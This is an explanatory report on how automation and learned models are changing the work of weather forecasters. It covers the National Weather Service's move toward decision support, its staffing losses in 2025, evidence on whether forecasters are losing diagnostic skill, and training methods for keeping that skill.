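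The Weather Service's 2017 catalogue compared a regional blend with the official forecasts for the central United States from February to May 2016. The blend was at least as good as the official forecasts for maximum temperature and the chance of rain. Blends did less well for some other elements, including wind. This fits the older comparisons, in which averaged guidance matched or beat local forecasters.

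Forecasters can still change the first draft. *Use of National Blend of Models for Forecast Consistency* (Wolyn, 2020) describes the aim as a good initial forecast that offices adjust when a change would alter its message. Raising tomorrow's maximum from 21 to 22°C would rarely alter the message, but lowering tonight's minimum from 1 to −1°C when roads are wet would.

The Weather Service now divides the work mainly by lead time, leaving days four to seven largely to the Blend. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology divides it more by type of weather, and its forecasters edit forecasts of extreme heat but seldom those of routine temperatures. The Australian approach has forecasters spend their time where their edits have helped before, but it requires the service to score those edits and show forecasters the results.

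The Weather Channel, a private US broadcaster, automates more. Its forecasters draw areas on a map and set filters that alter the data flowing through them, according to *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication* (Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues, 2022). The company calls this "human over the loop".

### From a forecast to advice

In *Evolving the National Weather Service to Build a Weather-Ready Nation*, Uccellini and Ten Hoeve (2019) made the National Weather Service's case for decision support while Uccellini was its director. They argued that the agency had to connect its forecasts and warnings directly to decisions that save lives and property, and that improving them was not enough. The agency has since added decision support to its mission statement. It provides this support to its "core partners", mainly emergency managers, water managers, other government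 agencies and the electronic media.

A forecast might give a 60 percent chance of thunderstorms this evening, with gusts of 60 miles an hour. An emergency manager responsible for an outdoor concert needs to know more. If the storms will most likely arrive between eight and ten, and clearing the site takes two hours, the manager has to decide by six whether to clear it. The forecaster can help the manager make that decision by explaining that the timing is uncertain by about an hour, that the gusts could bring down the stage lighting, and that radar should show by five whether the storms are forming early.

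Gampell, Marold and LaDue analysed interviews with eight forecasters from seven US offices in *Communication Complexities*. The forecasters said partners asked how severe an event would be, when it would happen and how confident the forecaster was. After an emergency manager asked for more specific timing, one office began showing separate hours for the areas west and east of a motorway, which emergency managers liked. When forecasters had no such feedback, they simplified their language without knowing whether partners preferred it. One admitted to sometimes issuing forecasts without knowing whom they affected. The Weather Service is testing the Brief Vulnerability Overview Tool, a map of partners' main local concerns that could help forecasters who do not know an area well.

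A sketch in the 2017 catalogue shows how advice changes as an event approaches. The adviser first sends partners the parts of the forecast relevant to them. Once dangerous weather looks likely, the adviser discusses possible scenarios with them and arranges overnight cover. If the danger grows, the adviser may join them in person. During the event, the adviser gives them live support, while a colleague monitors the observations and works with the adviser on warnings.

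Offices organised this work very differently at the time of the review. In some, only a few people dealt with partners, some had a dedicated shift, and in others everyone helped when needed. The National Weather Service's *Impact-Based Decision Support Operations* (January 2024) set a minimum standard. *Linking Key NWS Priorities to IDSS* (Foster, Edwards and Thomas, 2024) describes a national cycle of four phases: building relationships, getting ready, delivering the advice and evaluating it.

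### How much time automation frees

In the Weather Service's review, 97 office managers answered a question about grids, and more than 90 percent of them wanted their staff to spend less time on grids. They thought their forecasters were "on the fence". One manager reported that using a regional blend for days four to seven saved 90 to 120 minutes of grid preparation on the day and night shifts, and that the office had spent the time advising its partners.

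The review estimated that a shared forecast process could free the equivalent of 400 to 500 full-time posts nationally. It assumed that each office spent about two shifts a day on grids, or 14 a week. Elsewhere, the catalogue assumes that one meteorologist covers 4.2 shifts a week after leave and training. At that rate, 14 shifts require 3.3 people per office, or about 407 across the 122 offices. Rounding up to four per office gives 488.

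The estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that software would free all the time spent on grids. The catalogue notes that forecasters would still be at their desks to meet deadlines and prepare other products, and that the reviewers did no detailed feasibility study. Even if the office with the blend saved two hours on each of its two shifts, it would save four hours a day, compared with the 16 assumed in the national estimate. A full system could save more, though, because that office had automated only days four to seven.

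The saved time is also spread across shifts. The reviewers reached their figure of two shifts by estimating that forecasters spent 25 to 30 percent of each shift producing the forecast, and most offices ran six to eight forecasting shifts a day. Each person would therefore typically save about two hours per shift. An office can use those hours for telephone briefings, but it cannot easily combine them to staff a post at a state emergency centre.

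Forecasters still do some of the most demanding map work. Rudack reports that hazard grids are critical to users but take so long to produce that forecasters have little time left for decision support. Forecasters need these grids most in dangerous weather, when emergency managers also need the most advice, so the average time saved may overstate what an office saves during a storm.

### What officials use and whether it helps them

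Partners told the Weather Service's reviewers that the agency's advice improved their decisions. One said that staff could not understand the forecast during a recent event and that this delayed operations every day. That partner asked for a forecaster on site. The reviewers estimated that demand for decision support could be about twice what the agency was providing.

In their survey, most partners had used watches and warnings, online forecasts and forecasters' written discussions, but fewer than half had used the agency's online chat or had a forecaster work alongside them. Partners without a strong relationship with the agency reported making decisions almost as well as those with one. Those who received information within an hour did about as well as those who waited several days.

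The survey cannot establish whether the agency was giving some partners more help than they needed, as the reviewers suggested it might be, because partners rated their own decisions and did not all face the same weather. A water manager planning reservoir levels can wait days for an answer, while a fire chief needs one in ten minutes. Fast advice may be essential to the fire chief even if both report good decisions. The results do suggest that offices should give different partners different levels of service, and that the number of briefings is a poor measure of success.

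### The staffing losses of 2025

The Weather Service cannot use all the time it saves for advice when it is short of staff. *National Weather Service in 'transition' as hurricane season begins* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the agency lost more than 600 employees to the Trump administration's cuts in 2025. That is more than the 400 to 500 posts that the review aimed to free from grid work, although those who left included engineers and technicians. Automation may therefore help offices fill shifts instead of giving forecasters more time for partners.

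EconoTimes' *NOAA Workforce Fell Nearly 20% in 2025 as Strong El Niño Nears* (2026) reports that some offices lacked 24-hour cover that year. By June 2026 the Weather Service had hired about 274 of the 450 people it was allowed to hire, but still had over 300 fewer staff than at the start of 2025. It planned to hire about 150 more by the end of September, which would leave it over 150 below that level even if nobody else left.

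The new staff also have less experience. CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data* (2026) describes the open positions as mostly entry-level. Many of those who left had retired early after decades of service. Alan Gerard, a meteorologist who retired from NOAA in 2025, told Harvey that the agency had also lost people who could have mentored the next generation.

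The National Weather Service is reorganising at the same time. Its job advertisement *Physical Scientist/Hydrologist/Meteorologist* offers ten posts in new "Sector Operations Centers". Seven of the nine locations are state capitals, which would place staff closer to state officials. The 2017 review found that many offices were far from the officials they served because the agency had built them next to its radars.

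Forecasters failed to anticipate some dangerous storms in 2026, but the causes are unclear. *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season* (Dineen, 2026) reports that five tornadoes struck near Kansas City on 13 April after the local office had forecast no chance of any that afternoon. Several weather balloons in the region had gone up late or not at all that morning, possibly because of staff shortages, and the missing data could have harmed the forecast. Gerard found that the Weather Service's global model became less accurate between 2024 and 2025, but a spokesperson for the agency said there was no evidence that its models had degraded. Harvey reports that the agency has not studied the effect of the balloon changes in detail. Staffing, observations and the forecast process have all changed together, so a rise or fall in forecast quality since 2025 is weak evidence about whether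 moving forecasters' time from grids to advice has worked.

### Can forecasters explain a forecast they did not make?

Supporters of the change argue that forecasters now contribute most by interpreting the forecast and advising on it. The scores for blended guidance partly support this argument, because they show that forecasters lose little accuracy by leaving routine temperature forecasts unedited. The evidence that advice improves decisions comes mostly from reports by partners and forecasters.

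Critics reply that forecasters who no longer make the forecast cannot explain its weak points. This worry goes back at least to 1977, when Snellman complained that forecasters were becoming communicators of other people's guidance. An emergency manager's most useful question is often what could make the forecast wrong. A forecaster who has only looked at the Blend can report a one in ten chance of more than a foot of snow, but one who has analysed the storm can add that the heavy snow depends on cold air staying near the coast, and that a turn in the wind before nine o'clock would mean rain.

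The interviews that Gampell and colleagues analysed give the critics some support. One forecaster said that even a probability of 100 percent might not inspire confidence without experience of the guidance behind it. Gampell and colleagues concluded that experience, expertise and confidence reinforce one another. However, they inferred expertise from what forecasters said, without testing it, and did not compare forecasters who edited grids with those who did not.

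Editing grids is an inefficient way to learn about a storm, however. A forecaster can spend an hour smoothing temperatures along the border with the next office and learn nothing about the weather. The Weather Service's review suggested that producing the forecast left too little time for following observations and predicting the next few hours. The critics are likely to be right if forecasters spend all the time they save in briefings, but forecasters who use it to analyse the weather could become better at explaining the forecast's weak points.

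Stuart and colleagues ask whether editing an automated forecast is forecasting at all. They expect that as guidance improves, forecasters will control the grids only during high-impact events, but insist that forecasters must still examine observations and notice when the automation has gone wrong. They also warn that fear of staff cuts can damage morale and make forecasters harder to retain. These conclusions come from webinars and panel discussions, so they reflect what people in the profession expect rather than measurements of how well the new arrangement works.

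Splitting the work between an adviser and a colleague who watches the weather gives both more time, but the adviser depends on the colleague's analysis. Before each briefing, the colleague should tell the adviser which observation would most change the forecast and when it is due. If the emergency manager has to decide before it arrives, the adviser can say so, and the manager can plan for both outcomes.

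## Judging whether forecasters are losing diagnostic skill

An adviser who relies on a colleague's analysis of a storm needs that colleague to be good at diagnosis. For half a century, meteorologists have worried that forecasters are losing this skill because computers do so much of the forecasting. Their evidence has mostly been the accuracy of official forecasts, which is a poor measure of what forecasters could do on their own.

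### Snellman's warning

The best-known version of the worry that forecasters are losing diagnostic skill comes from Leonard Snellman, who headed the scientific services division of the US National Weather Service's Western Region. In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977), he wrote that forecasters could come to work, accept the computer's guidance, put it into words and go home without using their knowledge of meteorology, and that many already did. He called the practice "meteorological cancer" because it was growing slowly.

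He credited computers with the great improvement in US forecasts since the late 1950s, but he objected to managers who talked of confining forecasters to the first few hours of a forecast and leaving the rest to model output statistics, the statistical guidance that had become routine in 1972. Figures circulating at the time suggested that forecasters barely improved on that guidance for rain 24 and 36 hours ahead. They also had little reason to try, since departing from the guidance usually brought criticism when they were wrong but seldom praise when they were right.

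In response, the Western Region started a contest in December 1975. It scored each office's rain probabilities against the guidance, ranked the offices by how much they had improved on it, and sent out the results every week. Over the first winter, the forecasters' Brier score was 11.9 percent better than the guidance's. The improvement was 18.7 percent for the first 12 hours, 10.7 percent for the next 12 and 7.3 percent for the 12 after that. San Francisco did best, with an improvement of 35 percent in the first 12 hours, which Snellman partly credited to the film loops of satellite pictures that its forecasters could watch.

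A parallel comparison at 16 airports showed that a score can fail to reflect forecasters' skill. Forecasters correctly predicted 28 percent of the occasions when the cloud base was below 1,000 feet, while the guidance predicted 11 percent. The two still received about the same official score from the agency, because such low cloud made up only about 5 percent of the cases and had little effect on the total.

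The contest suggests that forecasters were neglecting their skill rather than losing it. Their lead over the rain guidance had been narrowing for several winters, but it widened in the first winter that managers paid attention to it. If they had lost the skill, they probably would not have recovered so quickly. The set of stations also changed that winter, so the size of the recovery is uncertain.

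Snellman was cautious about the rest of the evidence. The national centre's 30-hour pressure charts had stopped improving after 1969, but the underlying model had not improved much either, and he thought the model and the forecasters had probably both contributed. Forecasts for Chicago got slightly worse for six years and then recovered, and he said he needed more information to interpret this.

His remedy was to give forecasters more to do with the computer. They would use machines in their own offices to run small wind or rain models for a river basin, look up their recent errors, find similar past weather, and see the input values behind each statistical forecast. He wanted them involved at every lead time out to five days. He argued that asking forecasters to accept the guidance until a crisis came was like asking an athlete to perform in a big game without ever practising.

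Snellman had been more hopeful eight years earlier. In *Man-Machine Mix in Applied Weather Forecasting in the 1970's* (1969), he expected local forecasters to move gradually from evaluating the national guidance to accepting it and adapting it to their users' needs, and he thought trained people should find the work rewarding. In 1977, the first of his danger signs was forecasters acting more as communicators than as meteorologists.

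### How others took up the argument

Warnings that forecasters rely too heavily on models have recurred for decades. A Weather Service note, *It was only a guess…* (1986), described forecasters as "more and more dependent" on model guidance and urged them to learn when a particular run was going wrong. In 2003 Lance Bosart of the University at Albany warned that forecasters who relied on models every day instead of thinking for themselves risked failing badly when the weather was unusual. Chuck Doswell, a specialist in severe storms, remarked in 2011 that fewer forecasters had any idea what to do without models. Doswell knew many forecasters, but his remark cannot show when the decline began or how large it was.

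Participants in the forum that Stuart and colleagues summarised in 2006 took a different view. They expected forecasters to become communicators and interpreters, the role that had alarmed Snellman. One proposal compared forecasters to airline pilots, who let the aircraft fly itself and step in at critical moments. If the computers or the data failed, these "forecast managers" would go back to traditional forecasting. Snellman's point about the athlete applies here, because they would have had little practice at diagnosis when they most needed it.

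Grenci (2005) applied the word "cancer" to a different problem in television forecasting. Grenci, who taught at Pennsylvania State University and presented the weather on public television, objected to stations that broadcast detailed forecasts for three to ten days ahead as if the models were reliable at that range. Nearly a day before Hurricane Charley reached Florida in August 2004, at least one national broadcast predicted 6 to 10 inches of rain in the northern Mid-Atlantic states that weekend. A former student of Grenci's wanted to wait before giving snow totals for a storm in March 2001, but the news director insisted on figures well in advance. The heavy snow never reached the large north-eastern cities. The student evidently recognised that it was too early to give totals, so this is a case of commercial pressure rather than lost skill.

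In *The Possible Future Role of Humans in Weather Forecasting*, Harold Brooks of the National Severe Storms Laboratory argued against forecasters routinely trying to improve on the guidance. He cited US temperature guidance from 1993, which was within 5°F of the observed value 85 percent of the time and within 10°F more than 98 percent of the time. On those figures, a forecaster could make a big difference to about 14 of the 730 maximum and minimum temperatures forecast for a city each year.

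Brooks then imagined two forecasters. One moves the guidance one degree in the right direction every day that it is not exactly right. The other changes it only when it will be wrong by more than 10°F, and then forecasts the exact temperature. The daily adjustments reduce the root-mean-square error by 17.4 percent and the rare large corrections by 11.1 percent, although only the large corrections would help anyone. A forecaster who accepts the guidance on most days can therefore still be highly skilled, and passing it on unchanged may be the right decision. The important test is whether the forecaster would have noticed if it had been one of the 14 bad forecasts. Someone who works a fifth of the shifts would see only about three of these a year for any one city, which gives them very little practice and provides a very small sample for judging their skill.

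But Brooks shared some of Snellman's pessimism. He called the training of new Weather Service forecasters "shameful" and saw a significant chance that within 20 years people would do little but present the forecast. The argument has continued since learned models arrived. *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (2026) predicts changes throughout the work of forecasting centres, including the skills they need, and lists human expertise among the things they should maintain.

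### What better forecasts prove

Snellman predicted that the quality of official forecasts would "suffer significantly" if forecasters dropped out of the process. Forecasters have since handed much of the work to software, and official forecasts are far more accurate than they were in 1977, so he was wrong that they would get worse. But he also claimed that forecasts would be worse than the science of the day allowed, which could still be true even though forecasts have improved.

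The accuracy of official forecasts is a poor measure of forecasters' skill. In an invented example, the guidance has an average temperature error of 5 degrees and forecasters remove a tenth of it, so the official error is 4.5 degrees. Decades later the guidance has an error of 3 degrees and forecasters remove only a fiftieth, which leaves 2.94. The official forecast has improved by 35 percent, but the forecasters' contribution has fallen from 0.5 degrees to 0.06. Their smaller contribution would not prove that they had become less skilful, because better guidance leaves fewer errors that anyone could find. In 1969 Snellman noticed that the national centre's forecasters were making smaller improvements to the computer's pressure chart as the chart got better.

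The early records do not show forecasters falling behind. Polger, in *National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary April 1978 to March 1982*, found that local forecasts and the national guidance both improved, and that the average temperature gap between them was about the same as in the previous four years. Much later, Novak and colleagues found that forecasters were still much better than the raw US models at predicting heavy rain, but not much better than an automated average of several models. The forecasters could have gained most of their lead over the raw models by combining models sensibly, without working out what the atmosphere was doing.

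### Forecasts made without the models

Project Phoenix began in Winnipeg in early 2001 with the closest thing to a direct test of whether forecasters are losing diagnostic skill. Jay Anderson, a meteorologist with Environment Canada, said the office wanted to know whether forecasters could still use pencil and paper, and whether blind trust in the computer had made them lose their skill, according to MET-MAR's *Prévision au Canada. Les méthodes traditionnelles supérieures aux modèles* (2002). The project later became a training programme.

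*Project Phoenix* (McCarthy, Purcell and Ball, 2007) describes a two-week experiment in which three forecasters wrote the noon and late-afternoon public forecasts for Alberta, Saskatchewan and Manitoba. They started with the text of the automated forecast and had no other model output, only radar, satellite pictures, surface observations and weather balloon data. Their colleagues made the official forecasts as usual, with all the models.

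The Phoenix team beat both the automated forecasts and the official ones. MET-MAR reports an error score of 4.1 for the team, 37 percent lower than the 6.5 for the official forecasts. The office repeated the test a few months later and got the same result, and more than a dozen other groups then did a one-week version. Every group improved greatly on the automated forecasts and at least slightly on the official ones, but by a smaller margin than the first team. The first result may have been partly luck. The official forecasters may also have improved, since Anderson said the experiment had persuaded people to trust the models less.

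These results suggest that forecasters had not lost the ability to diagnose the weather. Within two weeks of losing the models, they did better than colleagues who still had them. As in Snellman's contest, they seem to have had the skill but not been using it, perhaps because reading model output took up time they could have spent on observations. The Phoenix teams also knew they were in a test, which may have made them try harder.

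One of the later groups consisted only of senior staff and another only of recent graduates. Both beat the official forecasts, so new forecasters in the early 2000s evidently had some skill without models. The two groups did not forecast the same weather, so their results don't allow a proper comparison between generations. The teams also had the automated text to start from, so their skill was not tested wholly unaided.

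The same office found that people added much less at longer range. Purcell and Carlsen describe a test run from 30 September to 15 December 2004. Carlsen, who had the office's best scores that year, used all the models to revise the automated forecasts for three to five days ahead in five cities. A deliberately crude computer routine also revised them. The routine never forecast a completely sunny day, and it raised the maximum temperature whenever the gap between the day's high and low was under nine degrees.

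| | Carlsen | Crude routine |
|---|---|---|
| Changes made | 495 | 748 |
| Share that improved the forecast | 72% | 76% |
| Reduction in overall error | 4% | 9% |

Carlsen's changes to the precipitation forecasts made them worse overall, and only 27 of the 75 were improvements. The test involved one person and one autumn, a season when the automated forecasts were at their weakest and a human should have had an advantage. The result is evidence against keeping forecasters involved out to five days, as Snellman wanted. It does not show that Carlsen had lost any skill, because the observations available that day may have contained little that anyone could have used to predict the rain four days later.

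A long failure of the models would be a weak natural experiment, because forecasters would still have the previous runs for the first day or two. An outage that ended within hours would yield only a handful of forecasts to score.

No published study appears to have tracked forecasters' unaided skill over several years. The claim that this skill has declined may be true, but it is based on impressions and on scores that combine forecasters' work with the models' output.

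### A measured case from medicine

Doctors have come closer to measuring any loss of skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied specialists who inspect the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the video. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

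The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations without AI (28.4 percent) before they began using it, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) after. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on how clinicians perform without AI after getting used to it.

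The results for beginners point the other way. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), endoscopists who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later work than those who had trained conventionally. The study had only six endoscopists, so a couple of talented trainees could account for the difference.

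Forecasting services can borrow the method of measuring people's performance without the machine, before and after its use became routine. The Polish result also makes it plausible that experienced people's unaided performance can drop within months. But the 6-point fall cannot be applied to forecasters, because their work is different. An endoscopist searches a moving picture for a few minutes at a time and may look less carefully after getting used to a machine that points out growths, whereas a forecaster builds an explanation from many sources. Forecasters also find out the next day whether they were right, while an endoscopist who misses a growth may never know. Weather services also have no "before" period to measure, because their staff have worked with guidance for their whole careers, so a service that starts measuring now can detect only further change.

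### A study that could settle the question

A weather service could begin by having each forecaster write a short analysis on about 20 ordinary shifts a year. Software would hide all model output until the forecaster had marked the fronts and low-pressure centres, named the main uncertainty and given probabilities for the next 12 hours. The forecaster would then look at the model output and issue the forecast as usual. At 20 minutes each, the analyses would take each forecaster less than seven hours a year. Forecasters could skip the exercise on days with dangerous weather, and the service would make up for those days with replays of past storms.

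Experts would compare each forecaster's analysis with one drawn later from all the observations, without knowing who made the forecaster's analysis or in which year. The service would grade the probabilities with a Brier score. Because some years are harder to forecast than others, it would also need a fixed standard for comparison. Snellman used the guidance to make wet and dry offices comparable, but today's guidance improves every year. A learned model with frozen weights would be a steadier standard and take little computing to run, although the analyses it starts from would still improve.

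The study would need many forecasters. Suppose experts mark each analysis out of 100, and one person's marks have a standard deviation of 20 points from case to case. With 20 cases a year, the change in that person's average between two years has a standard error of about 6 points, so a decline of 5 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Averaging the change over 50 forecasters working on different cases reduces the standard error to about 0.9 points, which would make an average decline of 5 points easy to detect.

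The service would have to track individual forecasters' scores as well as the average, because the average can fall when experienced staff retire, as many did from the US Weather Service in 2025, even though nobody has lost any skill. If the same people score lower after five years, they are losing skill. Newcomers are failing to acquire it if those with two years' experience in 2032 score lower than those with two years' experience did in 2027.

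Snellman's contest suggests another check, which is to publish a ranking of the offices for a few randomly chosen weeks. If scores jumped in those weeks, forecasters would have been neglecting a skill they still had, and a manager could fix that fairly easily. To find out whether automation caused any decline, the service could introduce its next large piece of automation at some offices a year or two before others, choosing the order at random.

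The service should also save the final forecasts, so it can check whether the forecasters with the best analyses catch more of the guidance's large errors. If they do, a decline in diagnostic skill would eventually harm the public. Otherwise, the decline would be much less of a concern.

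## Keeping skill through training and forecasting by hand

Forecasters can practise their diagnostic skill whether or not it is declining. They can draw weather maps by hand, write a forecast before seeing the guidance, replay past storms, enter contests, review their own errors, or work without some of the models. All of these take time from other work, and researchers have tested few of them well.

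### Drawing maps and writing forecasts first

To analyse a surface map by hand, a forecaster starts with a map that shows only station reports. The forecaster draws lines of equal pressure, marks fronts where temperature, dew point and wind change together, circles any report that doesn't fit, and then compares the drawing with the model's analysis for the same hour. The exercise takes perhaps 20 minutes and gives the forecaster practice in noticing observations that contradict the model. The University of Wisconsin–Madison has had students start its forecasting lab by analysing two maps by hand, one for the surface and one for about three kilometres up, before introducing them to the plotting software.

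Writing a forecast before opening the guidance takes about ten more minutes and trains forecasters to commit to an expectation that the guidance can then contradict. In an exercise by Samson at the University of Michigan, students predict whether the next day will be warmer or cooler, along with the chance of precipitation and the wind at noon, and give their reasons. The following day they explain why each forecast succeeded or failed. Samson grades the reasoning rather than the accuracy. Working forecasters should score accuracy too, because a poor forecast can come with a fluent explanation.

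Reviewing errors takes about ten minutes per forecast and helps forecasters find their biases. Brooks and Doswell (1996) showed that simple checks on a fairly small set of forecasts can reveal a lot, as long as the forecaster looks at more than one average. Suppose a forecaster's 30 temperature forecasts have no bias overall, but were 3 degrees too warm on the 10 days with wind off the sea and 1.5 degrees too cold on the other 20. The two errors cancel in the average, but the forecaster can correct both after sorting the days by wind direction.

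### Contests and a forecasting course in Seattle

In a forecasting contest, everyone predicts the same weather by the same deadline and gets a score soon afterwards. Entering takes a few minutes a day, and people learn from the regular scores how confident to be. In George Mason University's *CLIM 301 Weather Analysis and Prediction Lab*, students meet twice a week and at each meeting forecast three days of maximum and minimum temperatures for Dulles airport.

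A contest that scores only temperatures may teach little diagnosis, because contestants can do well by copying averaged guidance. *Weather Forecasting as a Learning Tool in a Large Service Course* describes a broader exercise at Iowa State University. Every spring about 200 students, mostly from other subjects, each make at least 25 forecasts and answer questions about cloud, the causes of precipitation, and whether the wind is bringing in warmer or colder air.

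The most useful evidence on how quickly people learn comes from the University of Washington. In *How long does it take to become a skillful forecaster?*, Bond analysed the daily forecasts of students in a forecasting course there between 1997 and 2007. Bond later published the study with Cliff Mass. Students made up to 33 forecasts for Oklahoma City, Pittsburgh, Fargo and Seattle, and 14 more for Seattle alone. The penalty for a rain forecast was its error in percentage points, divided by ten and squared. If it rained, a student who had given a 70 percent chance of rain lost 9 points, while one who had given 20 percent lost 64.

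The students' rain forecasts hardly improved during the course, probably, Bond thought, because the models were already so good. But local knowledge substantially improved short-range forecasts of cloud, wind and temperature. One intensive course was enough for the best students, but Bond thought most of the others would benefit from more practice. Exam results correlated only weakly with forecasting ability, at about 0.4, and so accounted for about 16 percent of the variation between students.

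The study had no comparison group that practised differently, so it can't show which part of the course helped. The students were also beginners, so a professional with ten years' experience might gain less from another 33 forecasts. Still, the results suggest practising forecasts where local knowledge matters, such as tonight's fog or wind, before spending hours on rain forecasts that the models already make well.

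Bond's students also had to work without model output statistics. A weather service could similarly hide selected models from one forecaster on a quiet shift while a colleague issues the official forecast. Hiding the learned models would show the forecaster how much their view of the weather depends on them. Project Phoenix removed nearly all model output and took three forecasters two weeks, but hiding one model for the first half hour of a shift takes very little staff time.

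### Feedback, and replaying rare storms

A forecaster who predicts tomorrow's temperature finds out within a day whether the forecast was right, and can do this hundreds of times a year. Forecasters get far less practice with dangerous storms. If an office has ten tornado situations a year and a forecaster works a fifth of the shifts, that forecaster will see about two a year and need 15 years to see 30.

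Forecasters can also draw the wrong conclusion from a few cases. Suppose a model is right in 70 percent of storms of a certain kind. A forecaster who has seen only one such storm has a 30 percent chance of having seen the model fail, and may conclude that it usually fails. After 15 storms, the chance that the model has failed in most of them is only 5 percent.

Simulators let forecasters see more cases. The US Weather Event Simulator replays a past storm at its original pace. *Using the Warning Event Simulator* (Ferree, Quoetone and Magsig, 2002), written when the tool was new, explains that forecasters watch radar images arrive, decide when to warn and issue practice warnings with their usual software. They get feedback afterwards. The simulator trains timing and decisions under pressure, which drawing a map does not. In the tornado example, one replay a month would raise the forecaster's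 experience from 2 cases a year to 14, so reaching 30 would take just over two years.

The National Weather Service's *Seasonal Readiness Simulations* (2022) requires forecasters to complete at least four simulations a year, including one before each significant weather season. According to *Warning Decision Training Division* (2025), from CIWRO, a research institute at the University of Oklahoma, new forecasters complete 60 hours of online training and then attend simulation workshops in person. In some exercises, they receive a score and immediate comments from experts.

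There is less evidence on whether simulations improve real warnings. In *Continuing Warning Decision Assessments with Enhanced Simulations*, Zwink, Lindley and colleagues (2024) describe one-hour cases that forecasters worked through alone while software saved their warnings. A cloud version, offered to six offices in Texas, Oklahoma and Kansas, produced data on 193 simulations. Forecasters differed unexpectedly in when they issued tornado warnings, even for classic rotating storms. Training officers can now ask those who warned late why they waited. But Zwink and colleagues did not report whether the forecasters' real warnings improved afterwards. To find out, the Weather Service could give extra simulations to randomly chosen offices before the storm season, then compare their warnings with other offices' warnings.

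Trainers already have many storms to replay. Each US office archives data from notable events, including model forecasts, so a trainer can choose a case in which the guidance was wrong. ECMWF keeps a Severe Event Catalogue, which usually covers how AIFS performed. These archives would also partly meet the Norwegian forecasters' wish for past cases. Trainers should also include days when severe weather looked likely but didn't occur.

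Replaying old storms with a learned model is harder. ECMWF's archive of AIFS forecasts goes back only to February 2024 for the single forecast and July 2025 for the ensemble (Plumridge and Haiden, 2025, *What you need to be aware of when using ECMWF's ML models*). A trainer could run today's model on a storm from 2015, but that storm may be in the model's training data. The forecast could then be better than it would be for a new storm, and forecasters would learn to trust the model too much.

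### What courses teach about learned models

Redmon (2025) of NOAA lists comprehensive forecaster training among the requirements for putting AI models into operation. ECMWF's *Machine Learning for operational forecasters* (2025) was a series of three one-hour webinars held in November.

Plumridge and Haiden, who led the second webinar, pointed out that predicting winds that are slightly too weak can lower a model's average error, just as smoothing can. They advised checking how much variation a model keeps at different scales. ECMWF's physics-based model starts to lose wind energy at scales of around 100 kilometres, whereas AIFS Single starts to lose it at about 1,000 kilometres one day ahead and 2,000 kilometres ten days ahead. A forecaster who sees a weak trough 500 kilometres wide on AIFS Single's ten-day map therefore can't assume that the real trough will be weak.

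This warning applies less to individual members of AIFS ENS, which don't have the same smoothing, according to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*. The average of all the members is also smooth, but because members that put a storm in different places partly cancel out. A forecaster should treat that smoothness as a sign of uncertainty and look at the individual members. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* describes other faults in the ensemble, including false patterns over high ground more than ten days ahead.

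Forecasters can check for other known weaknesses on the maps:

- Winds near the centre of a deep low may be too weak. Magnusson (2025), in *Machine Learning in NWP*, shows that AIFS underestimated the strongest winds of Storm Amy in October 2025, as it had in earlier storms.
- Variables may contradict one another. AIFS has predicted rain without cloud, and dew points higher than the air temperature.
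- Cloud cover may be too moderate. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* explains that the model predicts completely clear or overcast skies too rarely.

Lists of a model's known faults soon go out of date. AIFS Single used to predict rain day after day at certain fixed points, including one in the English Fens, even under clear skies. ECMWF traced the fault to the weight given to soil moisture in training and corrected it in July 2025. A forecaster who learned about the fault that spring and never checked again might have kept dismissing correct forecasts of rain at those points.

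Conditions outside the training data are harder to recognise, because a learned model's map can look normal even when the weather is unusual. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) examines one known concern, temperature bias in models trained on a cooler past climate. Forecasters can compare the forecast and the latest observations with local records. If either is close to a record, they should look at a physics-based model before relying on the learned one. But they shouldn't reject a learned forecast just because the weather is unusual. AIFS predicted the Gulf Coast snow of January 2025 without a clear parallel in its training data.

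Courses also need to teach when learned models do better. Magnusson presents a winter case in southern Germany in which ECMWF's physics-based model predicted too little cloud, and finds that AIFS reduces some of that model's systematic errors. A forecaster taught only the faults of AIFS might reject it on days when it is more accurate.

Longer courses are available. ECMWF's four-day course for forecasters in February 2026 used case studies in small groups, and its schedule included a session on learned models. Preparation takes up to eight hours, according to ESiWACE's *Use and interpretation of ECMWF products*. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) and Wageningen University developed a three-part online programme, described in KIT's *Training for a new era in weather and climate prediction*, that runs from March to December 2026. Its last part takes about 16 hours, but ECMWF's *Machine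 Learning for Earth Systems Modelling series moves into its final course* (2026) lists the main audience as researchers and model developers, not forecasters on shift.

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) was still preparing its own training plan in February 2026. *Update on WMO AI Activities and Capacity Development Actions* (Bouchet, 2026) says the plan should focus on forecasting and warnings rather than abstract AI theory. Members of a WMO panel stressed that greater reliance on AI should not weaken forecasters' core skills, according to WMO's *Report of the 12th Meeting (EC-CDP-12)* (2026). Nobody appears to have published a test of whether any of these courses changes how well forecasters use learned models.

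### A weekly plan for a junior forecaster

The plan below is an illustration that no service has tested. It assumes a 40-hour week and a colleague who can cover urgent work.

| Activity | How often | Average minutes a week |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a surface map from observations alone | Three shifts | 60 |
| Write a forecast with reasons before opening the guidance | The same three shifts | 30 |
| Review each forecast the next day | Three times | 30 |
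| Replay a past storm for an hour, then discuss it for half an hour | Every other week | 45 |
| Enter the office forecasting contest | Five shifts | 15 |
| Work without the learned models | One quiet shift | 30 |
| **Total** | | **210** |

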